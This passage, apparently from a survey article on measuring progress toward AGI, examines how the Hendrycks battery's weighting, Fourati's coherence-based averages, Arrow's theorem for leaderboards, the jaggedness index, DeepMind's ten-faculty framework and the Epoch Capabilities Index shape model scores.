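The total depends on the grader. The 3 points for voice go to natural-sounding speech and to conversation without long delays or too many interruptions, but neither has a numerical pass mark. The two sets of Raven's matrices are private, which prevents models from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They publish the points for each area but no margin of error or comparison of independent graders. A difference of two or three points between models would therefore be hard to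 interpret, though grading alone surely can't explain the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

GPT-5 was tested in its "Auto" mode. According to the paper, it often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. The speed tasks penalize delays, so a setting that improves reasoning could lower the system's speed score.

### How much depends on the weights

"A Definition of AGI" calls its weights one of many possible configurations, and others are easy to try. Speed could get less weight because it depends partly on the hardware a model runs on. Requiring hearing is odd, since a deaf person can be as well educated as anyone. Memory could get more weight because so much other work relies on it.

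| Change to the weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% |
| Leave out long-term memory storage | 30% | 63% |
| Leave out speed and auditory processing | 30% | 60% |
| Count long-term memory storage twice | 25% | 52% |
| Leave out mathematics, and reading and writing | 21% | 46% |

If long-term memory storage is left out of the test, GPT-5 scores 57 of 90 points, or 63%. If speed and auditory processing are left out instead, it scores 48 of 80, or 60%. Dropping any single part leaves the score between 52% and 63%, so it is fairly stable under modest changes. Only a lopsided choice, such as removing GPT-5's two best parts, would push the score below half.

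Anyone who accepts the tests and the grading has to accept that GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4 and was not AGI by this definition, almost regardless of how the parts are weighted. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every part, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. It has full marks only in mathematics and in reading and writing, so it falls short of 100% unless every other part has a weight of zero. The 57% figure depends more heavily on the weights, so it is much less secure than either conclusion.

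Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the battery a major improvement over narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage would get 9 points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

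They compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest components, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If so, the overall score needs a floor rule, or at least an average that gives weak abilities an extra penalty. Changing the weights in an ordinary average will not produce either.

### Do human tests measure the same abilities in a machine?

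A test has construct validity for a group of test-takers if it measures the intended ability in that group. Psychologists have spent decades checking this for people, but their results do not automatically apply to language models, because a model may reach the right answer in a way that no person would.

The battery's test of working memory for text includes tasks such as repeating a short list of words and numbers in order. A person must hold the list in mind after hearing it, so longer lists are harder. A language model has the list in its context window and can refer back to it while writing the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on the test, but for them the task may be closer to copying from a page than to remembering.

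Raven's matrices raise a different problem, because a model's low score on the picture puzzles probably reflects poor vision more than poor reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on the pictures, but that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when they received the same puzzles as text. Psychologists can treat the test as one of reasoning in people with normal sight because they see the shapes easily. The battery handles the problem quite well by giving 2 points to each version. GPT-5's 2 of 4 on induction would be consistent with full marks for the text and none for the pictures.

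A high score can also mislead. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests. Unlike a person with the same score, it could do nothing except answer the kinds of question in those tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They treat Raven's matrices as a direct measure of abstract reasoning only, not of overall intelligence. Their battery also covers speech, images, essays and much else, so a program with one narrow skill, like Sanghi and Dowe's, would score very few points. But this breadth does not establish that each of the ten parts measures the ability it is named for, and the checks for memorization show only whether a model has seen the answers before.

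Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, objects more generally that standardized human tests do not by themselves establish construct validity for machines. They also do not establish measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Psychologists check for invariance before they compare, say, speakers of two languages, and a comparison between people and language models needs it at least as much. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that IQ tests such as Raven's are imperfect measures of human intelligence and that tests for AGI are also flawed.

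The battery also relies less on human tests than its origins suggest. It includes some designed for people, such as Raven's matrices and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. But many of its pass marks refer to benchmarks that AI researchers built for machines, including GSM8K, SimpleQA and ImageNet (a collection of labeled photographs). The century of evidence behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does not cover these benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues link most tasks to a narrow ability in the theory, but they name none for avoiding made-up facts or for the quality of a synthetic voice, which together are worth 7 points. The theory is also open to dispute, and they refer readers to two papers from 2019 on its strengths and limitations.

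One way to find out would be to give the battery to many different AI systems and run a factor analysis on the results. If the tasks fell into roughly the same ten groups as they do in people, the labels would mean something similar for machines. Two models from the same company are far too few for such an analysis.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-5 can solve arithmetic word problems needs only the result, however the model reaches it. It matters more when someone uses a working memory score of 4 out of 10 to predict performance on tasks outside the battery. Decades of research support such predictions for people, but they are still guesses for GPT-5, so it is safer to treat the 57% score as a summary of what the model did on these tasks than as a measurement of its intelligence.

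### No published score for newer models

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both scores date from October 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer among the most capable models, so 57% is out of date as a figure for current AI. Updating it would require repeating the grading, and the visual tasks would be a good place to start because GPT-6 Astra now detects and outlines objects well.

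In an essay with Hiscott, Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers later cross-posted the essay, he added that the latest models had made him more confident, but he gave no new score. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing and speed. They thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough, though perhaps one no larger than the arrival of the first reasoning models in 2024. The forecast depends on that breakthrough, because a model that still scored zero for memory storage could not exceed 90% overall.

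## One GPT-5 profile, several totals: how the choice of average decides the result

Changing the weights of the battery's ten parts usually moves GPT-5's score by only a few points. Changing the kind of average can move it by dozens. In October 2025, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and combined them in a stricter way. GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The 58 is an earlier total, which Hendrycks and colleagues have since corrected to 57.)

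Fourati objects to using an ordinary average because full marks in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, which he calls coherent sufficiency.

### A family of averages

His method uses the generalized mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*. Raise every score to the power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*. For *n* scores, s₁ to sₙ:

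M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The lower the exponent, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. A system with only two scores, 90 and 10, shows the effect:

| Exponent | Name | Result for 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 |
| Falling without limit | Minimum | 10 |

At *p* = 1 the powers change nothing, which leaves the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. Here that is the square root of 900, or 30. Doubling any score raises the geometric mean by the same factor, so going from 10 to 20 raises it as much as going from 45 to 90.

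Low scores pull the harmonic mean down further. If a driver covers one stretch of road at 90 km/h and another of equal length at 10 km/h, the average speed is the harmonic mean of the two, 18 km/h, because the slow stretch takes nine times as long. As *p* falls further, the lowest score counts for more, and in the limit the formula becomes a floor rule, where the total equals the lowest score.

Fourati considers the minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest ability does. He calculates the mean for every exponent *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On a graph, this is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. A system with 57 on every ability would get 57 at every exponent, so its area score would also be 57. GPT-5's area score is much lower because its abilities are uneven.

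The range of exponents is also a choice. With the corrected scores, GPT-5 averages about 45 for exponents between 0 and 1 but only about 1 for exponents between −1 and 0, which gives an area score of about 23. If the range ran from −2 to 1, the score would drop to roughly 15. Fourati gives a good reason for avoiding extreme exponents, but not for stopping at −1 in particular.

### GPT-5's ten scores by hand

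On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which gives an arithmetic mean of 57. The zero is for long-term memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor, "GPT-6?", that raises this score to 30 and changes nothing else. Its arithmetic mean is 60, its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores) is about 54, and its harmonic mean (10 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals) is about 49.

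| Memory storage score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 10 or 15 | Almost 0 | About 23 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 54 |

A score of 10 in this table corresponds to a single point on the battery. GPT-5 might earn that point if a grader counted ChatGPT's saved notes as part of the system. That decision would add 1 to the arithmetic mean but more than double the area score. Fourati's formula would produce just as large an increase if the zero were for hearing or speed, whether or not that ability mattered as much. He could still argue that the increase is right for memory, because going from none to some is a major improvement.

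The top row gives two geometric means because the result depends on the scale used when replacing zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the nine other scores were. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. With this constant, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 10 if scores run from 0 to 100 and about 15 if they run from 0 to 1. Fourati's main formula uses the 0-to-100 scale, but the 16 he reports for GPT-5 fits the 0-to-1 scale, given his slightly higher total.

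No measurement of GPT-5 supports either figure. Replacing the zero with 1 out of 100, still a very poor score, would give a geometric mean of 39. The area score is more stable, changing by less than a point between the two scales, but the same replacement would raise it from about 23 to 36.

Strict averages also depend on how finely the battery divides each ability, because smaller divisions tend to produce more zeros. GPT-5 scored 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, although it missed the only point available for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within that ability, the 70 falls to 19. He concludes that even 24% overall is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. A more cautious conclusion is that the score depends on these divisions.

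### Do other tests support the lower score?

Fourati argues that outside benchmarks agree better with his measure than with the arithmetic mean. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 at its "high" setting about 10%. Both scores are closer to his 24% than to the mean of 58%. For GPT-4 he uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which it scored about 6%, close to its area score of 7%.

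This is weak evidence because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions. With easier puzzles, GPT-5 might have scored 57%, and the same argument would have favored the arithmetic mean. The comparison also covers only two models, each with its own benchmark, and the battery tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, not in either of the versions tested on ARC-AGI-2.

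Scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard also depend on the choice of average. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, 2025) reports an accuracy of 23.9% for the best general-purpose model, but the highest harmonic mean across tasks for any such model is only 9.8%. GPT-4's 6% is probably also a harmonic mean, which would explain why it is closer to a strict average than to a lenient one.

Fourati's second test uses 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, covering science, mathematics, coding, images, video and long documents. He reports an area score of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest of four models, although it scored only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. The close match between the area score and ARC-AGI-2 does not hold for this set of benchmarks.

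The benchmark scores he reproduces give these averages:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first under all three averages, but second place depends on which one is used. GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean but behind it on the other two, largely because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%.

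The harmonic means are very low largely because of one benchmark, MathArena Apex, a set of difficult contest problems on which three of the four models scored below 2%. Without it, GPT-5.1's harmonic mean would rise from 11 to 28 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7 to 30. Most people would presumably also fail these problems, so a low score on them is hardly the kind of basic gap that a strict average is meant to expose. Fourati cautions that a total covers only what its benchmarks test. The 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and the 24% for GPT-5 can't be compared because they come from different tests.

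### Combining rankings instead of scores

Some leaderboards rank the models on each task and combine the rankings instead of averaging scores. This avoids adding unlike quantities, but it is limited by a theorem about combining voters' rankings that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

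Their version has four conditions. The rule must work for any combination of task rankings of three or more models. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking must do the same. No single task may determine the overall ranking by itself. The overall order of two models must depend only on how the tasks rank those two. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all four conditions.

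Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and then add a fourth model, D:

| Number of tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A common rule ranks models by how many times they beat another model across all tasks. Without D, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, for 10 wins. B also has 10 wins and C has 7, so A and B tie. When D is added, B beats it on nine tasks and A beats it on only six, so B leads A by 19 to 16, even though the order of A and B is unchanged on every task. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

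Majority voting between pairs of models would prevent this, but in the same example it produces a cycle. Without D, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no model beats both of the others.

These problems also occur with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. The researchers found circles in 51 subjects, and in 44 they could reverse the order of two models by adding another. On high school world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. The researchers were searching for such failures, so the counts show that failures are possible in most subjects but not how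 often they occur on an ordinary leaderboard.

Gordienko and colleagues also show that the problem goes away if the models can be lined up so that the ranking on each measure peaks at one model and falls with distance from it on either side. Majority voting then always gives a consistent order. This pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or about 41%. Arrow's theorem allows for every combination of rankings, but real benchmark results are often more regular.

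Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the order of the models varied from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. This complicates measuring generality, because a wide range of tasks would cover more abilities but give a less stable ranking than a set of near-identical tasks.

### What a common scale makes possible

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores on a common scale, because these averages use the size of the differences between scores and not only their order. Each generalized mean calculates a system's total from that system's scores alone, so GPT-5's 57% stays the same whichever other models are tested, and the resulting ranking cannot be circular.

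In an arithmetic mean, ten points in hearing count the same as ten points in mathematics, so the scores have to be comparable. If the models' scores are far apart on one task and close together on the rest, that task can largely decide the ranking. Zhang and Hardt tested this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which pulls the models' scores together but should preserve their order on that task. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six tasks, this could move a model by 45% of the length of the ranking, even with at least half of each task left intact.

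Geometric and harmonic means also need a meaningful zero. Adding ten points to every score raises every system's arithmetic mean by ten, so their order stays the same, but it can change their order under a geometric mean. A zero on the battery may mean only that a system missed a pass mark, so it is risky to use an average that falls sharply when a score is zero without checking what each zero means.

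### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

An arithmetic mean may describe a system's usefulness better than its weakest score does if cheap help is available where the system is weak. AI developers give a model a long context window to make up for its lack of long-term memory, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall, much as people with poor memories keep diaries.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts are expensive and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can look up facts, but it does not give the model a lasting memory of its own interactions. This objection is convincing for long jobs but matters much less to someone who asks a model a single question.

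The case against letting strong abilities compensate for weak ones is strongest when a task needs every ability and nobody can supply the missing one. Suppose a job has ten steps, each relying on a different part of the battery, and treat each score as the chance of completing its step, though the scores are not really probabilities. With a zero for memory, GPT-5 would never finish the job. Even if its memory score were 30, its chance of completing all ten steps would be about 0.2%, far below its weakest score, so a floor rule would be too generous for a job like this.

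Fourati also draws on research into how limited working memory can hold back human reasoning. The same abilities may not limit one another in a language model, and few real jobs use all ten parts equally. The best exponent therefore depends on the job and on what help is available.

Aguilera Briones argues that choices such as the battery's weights must be disclosed, even though the psychological theory behind the battery is independent of AI. The exponent should be disclosed too. Fourati recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside a stricter score and accepts that no single number fully captures general intelligence. Comparing his averages with how often different systems complete whole jobs would test the averages better than checking whether they agree with ARC-AGI-2.

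## Gemini's capability profile and the jaggedness index

Fourati's stricter averages lower a system's total when its abilities are uneven, so a low total may mean that the system is mediocre at everything or that it has one bad gap. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed measuring unevenness separately, with a single number they call the jaggedness index. A system would still have a level, which depends on its floor, but developers could publish its capability profile and jaggedness index beside that level. Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

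### What to put in the profile

Morris and colleagues consider three kinds of profile. One lists cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory. Theories like Cattell-Horn-Carroll have about 10 to 20 broad categories, few enough to fit on a model card (the summary that developers publish with a model) but enough to show the main strengths and gaps. But a list based on human minds can leave out abilities that only machines have. Users also can't easily tell what a low score for working memory means in practice until research links such scores to real tasks.

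A profile of practical skills, such as writing and coding, is easier to understand, and many benchmarks for these skills already exist. But the American O*NET database has 232 work activities and the European ESCO database has about 14,000 skills, which is far too many for a profile. Someone has to choose a shorter list, and may have no clear principle for choosing it. The list would also go out of date as AI changes jobs and education.

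The last kind of profile covers deployed impacts, based on records of what people and companies use AI for. Such a profile is useful to policymakers, but it lags behind the technology and shifts as the economic value of tasks changes. It seems the least suitable for placing a new model on a level, because a new model has no record of use.

### How the index works

The calculation first puts every test on a common human scale by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. The result is a z-score, where 1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group.

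Some z-scores would be enormous, because a machine can be thousands of times better than people at a task like arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit *C*, for which they suggest 3, so that any score outside the range from −3 to 3 is moved to the nearer end. If human scores follow a bell curve, a z-score of 3 is close to the 99.9th percentile.

The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's own clipped z-scores. For *N* tasks with clipped scores z₁ to z_N and mean z̄:

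J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N)

With a limit of 3, the index runs from 0 to 3. A model gets 0 if its score relative to people is the same on every task, whether that score is high or low. It gets 3 if half its scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

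| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are 3.01 apart, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, so its index is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and its profile is more even because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

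A smoother model isn't clearly better than an uneven one. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with superhuman skill in a narrow field but no common sense could cause accidents, but also that gaps keep a system dependent on human help. A smooth system whose weakest abilities are improving may be more able to carry out a complex plan by itself, including a harmful one. Morris and colleagues also expect uneven systems to complement workers, whereas a smoother system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheap enough to replace people quickly. These are hypotheses that the Gemini example can't test.

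### Problems with the index

The comparison between the models uses only two tasks, and adding a third could reverse it, even if both models scored the same on that task. If both were at the human average on the third task, their indices would be 1.25 and 0.99. If both were two standard deviations below the average, the indices would be 1.70 and 1.76, and Gemini 3 Pro would be the more uneven of the two.

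The two tests also have different reference groups. Students qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics comparison as one with experts. They do not describe the ARC-AGI-1 group that way. Both z-scores count standard deviations, but the 1.99 on the AIME is measured against a more selected group than the −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, so the two are not on the same scale.

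Suppose we used ordinary adults for both tests. Most would probably get almost no AIME questions right, so both models would reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.91 to 1.26. Gemini 3 Pro would still be smoother, but both would look considerably more uneven than in the published example.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect AIME score of 15 corresponds to a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score to 1.57. A model that answered everything correctly on both tests would therefore have an index of 0.47, despite showing no weakness on either. This may explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's smoothness. Its predecessor had already scored 13.20 out of 15 in mathematics, which left little room for measurable improvement.

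Clipping has the opposite effect. If a system's z-scores on three tasks are 3.5, 10 and 40, clipping reduces each to 3, and the index is 0, which means perfectly smooth. This is harmless for someone who only wants to know where a system falls short of people. But the index is also meant to detect dangerous spikes, and it would not change if the system's hacking score rose from 3.5 to 40. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative based on medians, which extreme scores affect less.

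Even a well-measured index can't replace the profile, which shows how a model does on each task. A model with z-scores of 0 and −3 is average at one task and close to the worst at the other, but its index is 1.50, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Ten faculties and one group of people

Two months later, Burnell and colleagues proposed a more careful way to build a profile. Three of them, including Morris, had also worked on the January paper. The ten faculties in their framework are:

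| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach |
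| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well |

The last two combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues think that earlier efforts, including the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The new list has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition. It has no entry for speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure on every task.

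A system could also score higher on memory under this framework than on the battery where GPT-5 scored zero. Burnell and colleagues ask how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so ChatGPT's saved notes would presumably count if they are built into the system.

The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard. The formats should also vary, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer.

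Testers then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This removes the worst flaw in the Gemini example, since every score would refer to the same population.

Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles with no overall total, so they don't have to choose weights for the faculties. Testers must still combine scores within each faculty, because each has many tasks. They could average the scores or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each question. A high average for perception could still hide an inability to count objects.

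### Three patterns in a profile

Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns that a profile might show, using hypothetical systems:

| Pattern | What they conclude |
|---|---|
| Below the human median on at least one faculty | Significant weaknesses; likely to struggle in some real situations |
| Above the median on all ten | Matches at least half the sample; likely to do well in many real situations |
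| At the 99th percentile on all ten | Matches almost anyone in the sample across all the faculties |

The top two rows amount to a floor rule with the median as the pass mark, which is stricter than it sounds. Suppose every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 among people and scores follow a bell curve. Only about 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten faculties. The other 10 people would have the pattern that supposedly shows significant weaknesses, though many of them would be competent adults. A system at the 49th percentile on one faculty and the 90th on the rest would show the same pattern.

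The claim that a system with the second pattern matches at least half the sample is true only of each faculty separately, because the system beats a different half each time. On the same assumptions, a system just above the median on every faculty would beat only about 1 person in 11 on all ten at once. The pattern supports the narrower claim that the system is no worse than a typical member of the sample in any faculty.

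Far fewer people, perhaps 1 in 100,000, would reach the 99th percentile on everything, again assuming correlations of 0.5. Even then, Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a profile, since no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They considered requiring the system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate, and one exceptional participant could change the result.

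They say that a system behind people on any faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence, so a system with the first pattern has not done so. They don't specify which pattern would count as AGI, and they say the evidence needed to go further is still missing. Nobody has established how much a weakness in each faculty matters in real work, and AI systems may have important abilities that the ten faculties don't cover.

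Measurement error is another reason to be cautious about a sharp cutoff. A system may give very different answers when it repeats a task, a badly worded prompt can lower its score, and a test of attention may partly measure something else. When a system has to meet ten thresholds, one unlucky result is enough to change which ones it meets. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an estimate of uncertainty for every score.

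### Testing a whole system

The January index compares a model alone with people who have no tools, whereas the March framework tests the whole system. Burnell and colleagues argue that companies often do not disclose how a system's parts work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that testing the model alone would not show how the product behaves in use.

They acknowledge that the same model can therefore appear more intelligent when it has a better harness (the software around it), much as a person might with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the score no longer reflects its memory.

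Burnell and colleagues would decide such cases test by test. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but if both people and the AI system can search, the task measures searching instead of the ability it was meant to test. Testing the whole system with its tools seems right for deciding what a product can do, but a profile of separate mental abilities needs some tests with the tools switched off.

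### New tests since March 2026

The framework needs tests that did not exist when Google DeepMind published it. On 17 March 2026, the company opened a competition on Kaggle, a data science contest website, to get more of them built. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced a 16 April deadline and a $200,000 prize pool, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

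*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes a test of executive functions in which a model schedules employees' shifts. Ordinary optimization software can find the best schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The problems range from 105 slots to 3,360. Across the models tested, the mean score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

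| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Planning results depend heavily on problem size. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average of these four but the second-highest score on large problems. A profile that reported only the average would not show this.

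The test compares models with a perfect schedule, not with people. A score of 53.8 on the large problems could still be much better than what a person would get filling 3,360 slots by hand. To turn such scores into the percentiles that the framework requires, testers would have to give the same problems to a representative sample of adults, which is slower and more expensive than running another model.

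GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They measured how accurately each model judged its own confidence and whether it declined to answer when it was unsure. A model may do well on only one of these measures, for example by reporting low confidence and then answering anyway. GAUGE and the scheduling test each cover part of one faculty, so neither provides a full profile.

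Test coverage is also incomplete for the newest models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) noted that nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Google DeepMind released a different kind of test in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. But their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted only if the model got all four versions right on every attempt.

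A profile based on single attempts would miss this difference. Kelly and colleagues compared the share of groups in which a model succeeded at least once with the share in which it was consistently right, and the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common visual errors involved positions, directions or paths, followed by miscounted objects. He adds that 432 of the 544 questions are private, which fits the March protocol's preference for hidden tasks.

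The exam is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how common they are. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for their "Shock Value", or how surprising it would be for a leading model to get them wrong, so Narayanan's objection about selected tasks applies too. People also make careless mistakes when they answer similar questions repeatedly, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of being right every time.

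## The Epoch Capabilities Index and attempts to compute generality

A ten-faculty profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose needs new tests and a large sample of people to take them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead uses existing test results. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. GPT-5 scores 150, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The index doesn't require anyone to choose a weight for each ability, or every model to be tested on the same benchmarks.

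### How item response theory works

If one student gets 73% on an easy exam and another gets 27% on a hard one, the raw scores don't show who is better. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can be used to compare the students by estimating their abilities and the exams' difficulties at the same time. This works as long as enough other students took both exams.

In Epoch's version, the students are AI models and the exams are benchmarks. Each model has an ability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, links them:

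expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as ability rises above the difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes.

An easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 130 and a hard one a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 is 10 points above the first and 10 points below the second, so its expected scores are 73% and 27%. If the two exams had these values, the two students would be equally able.

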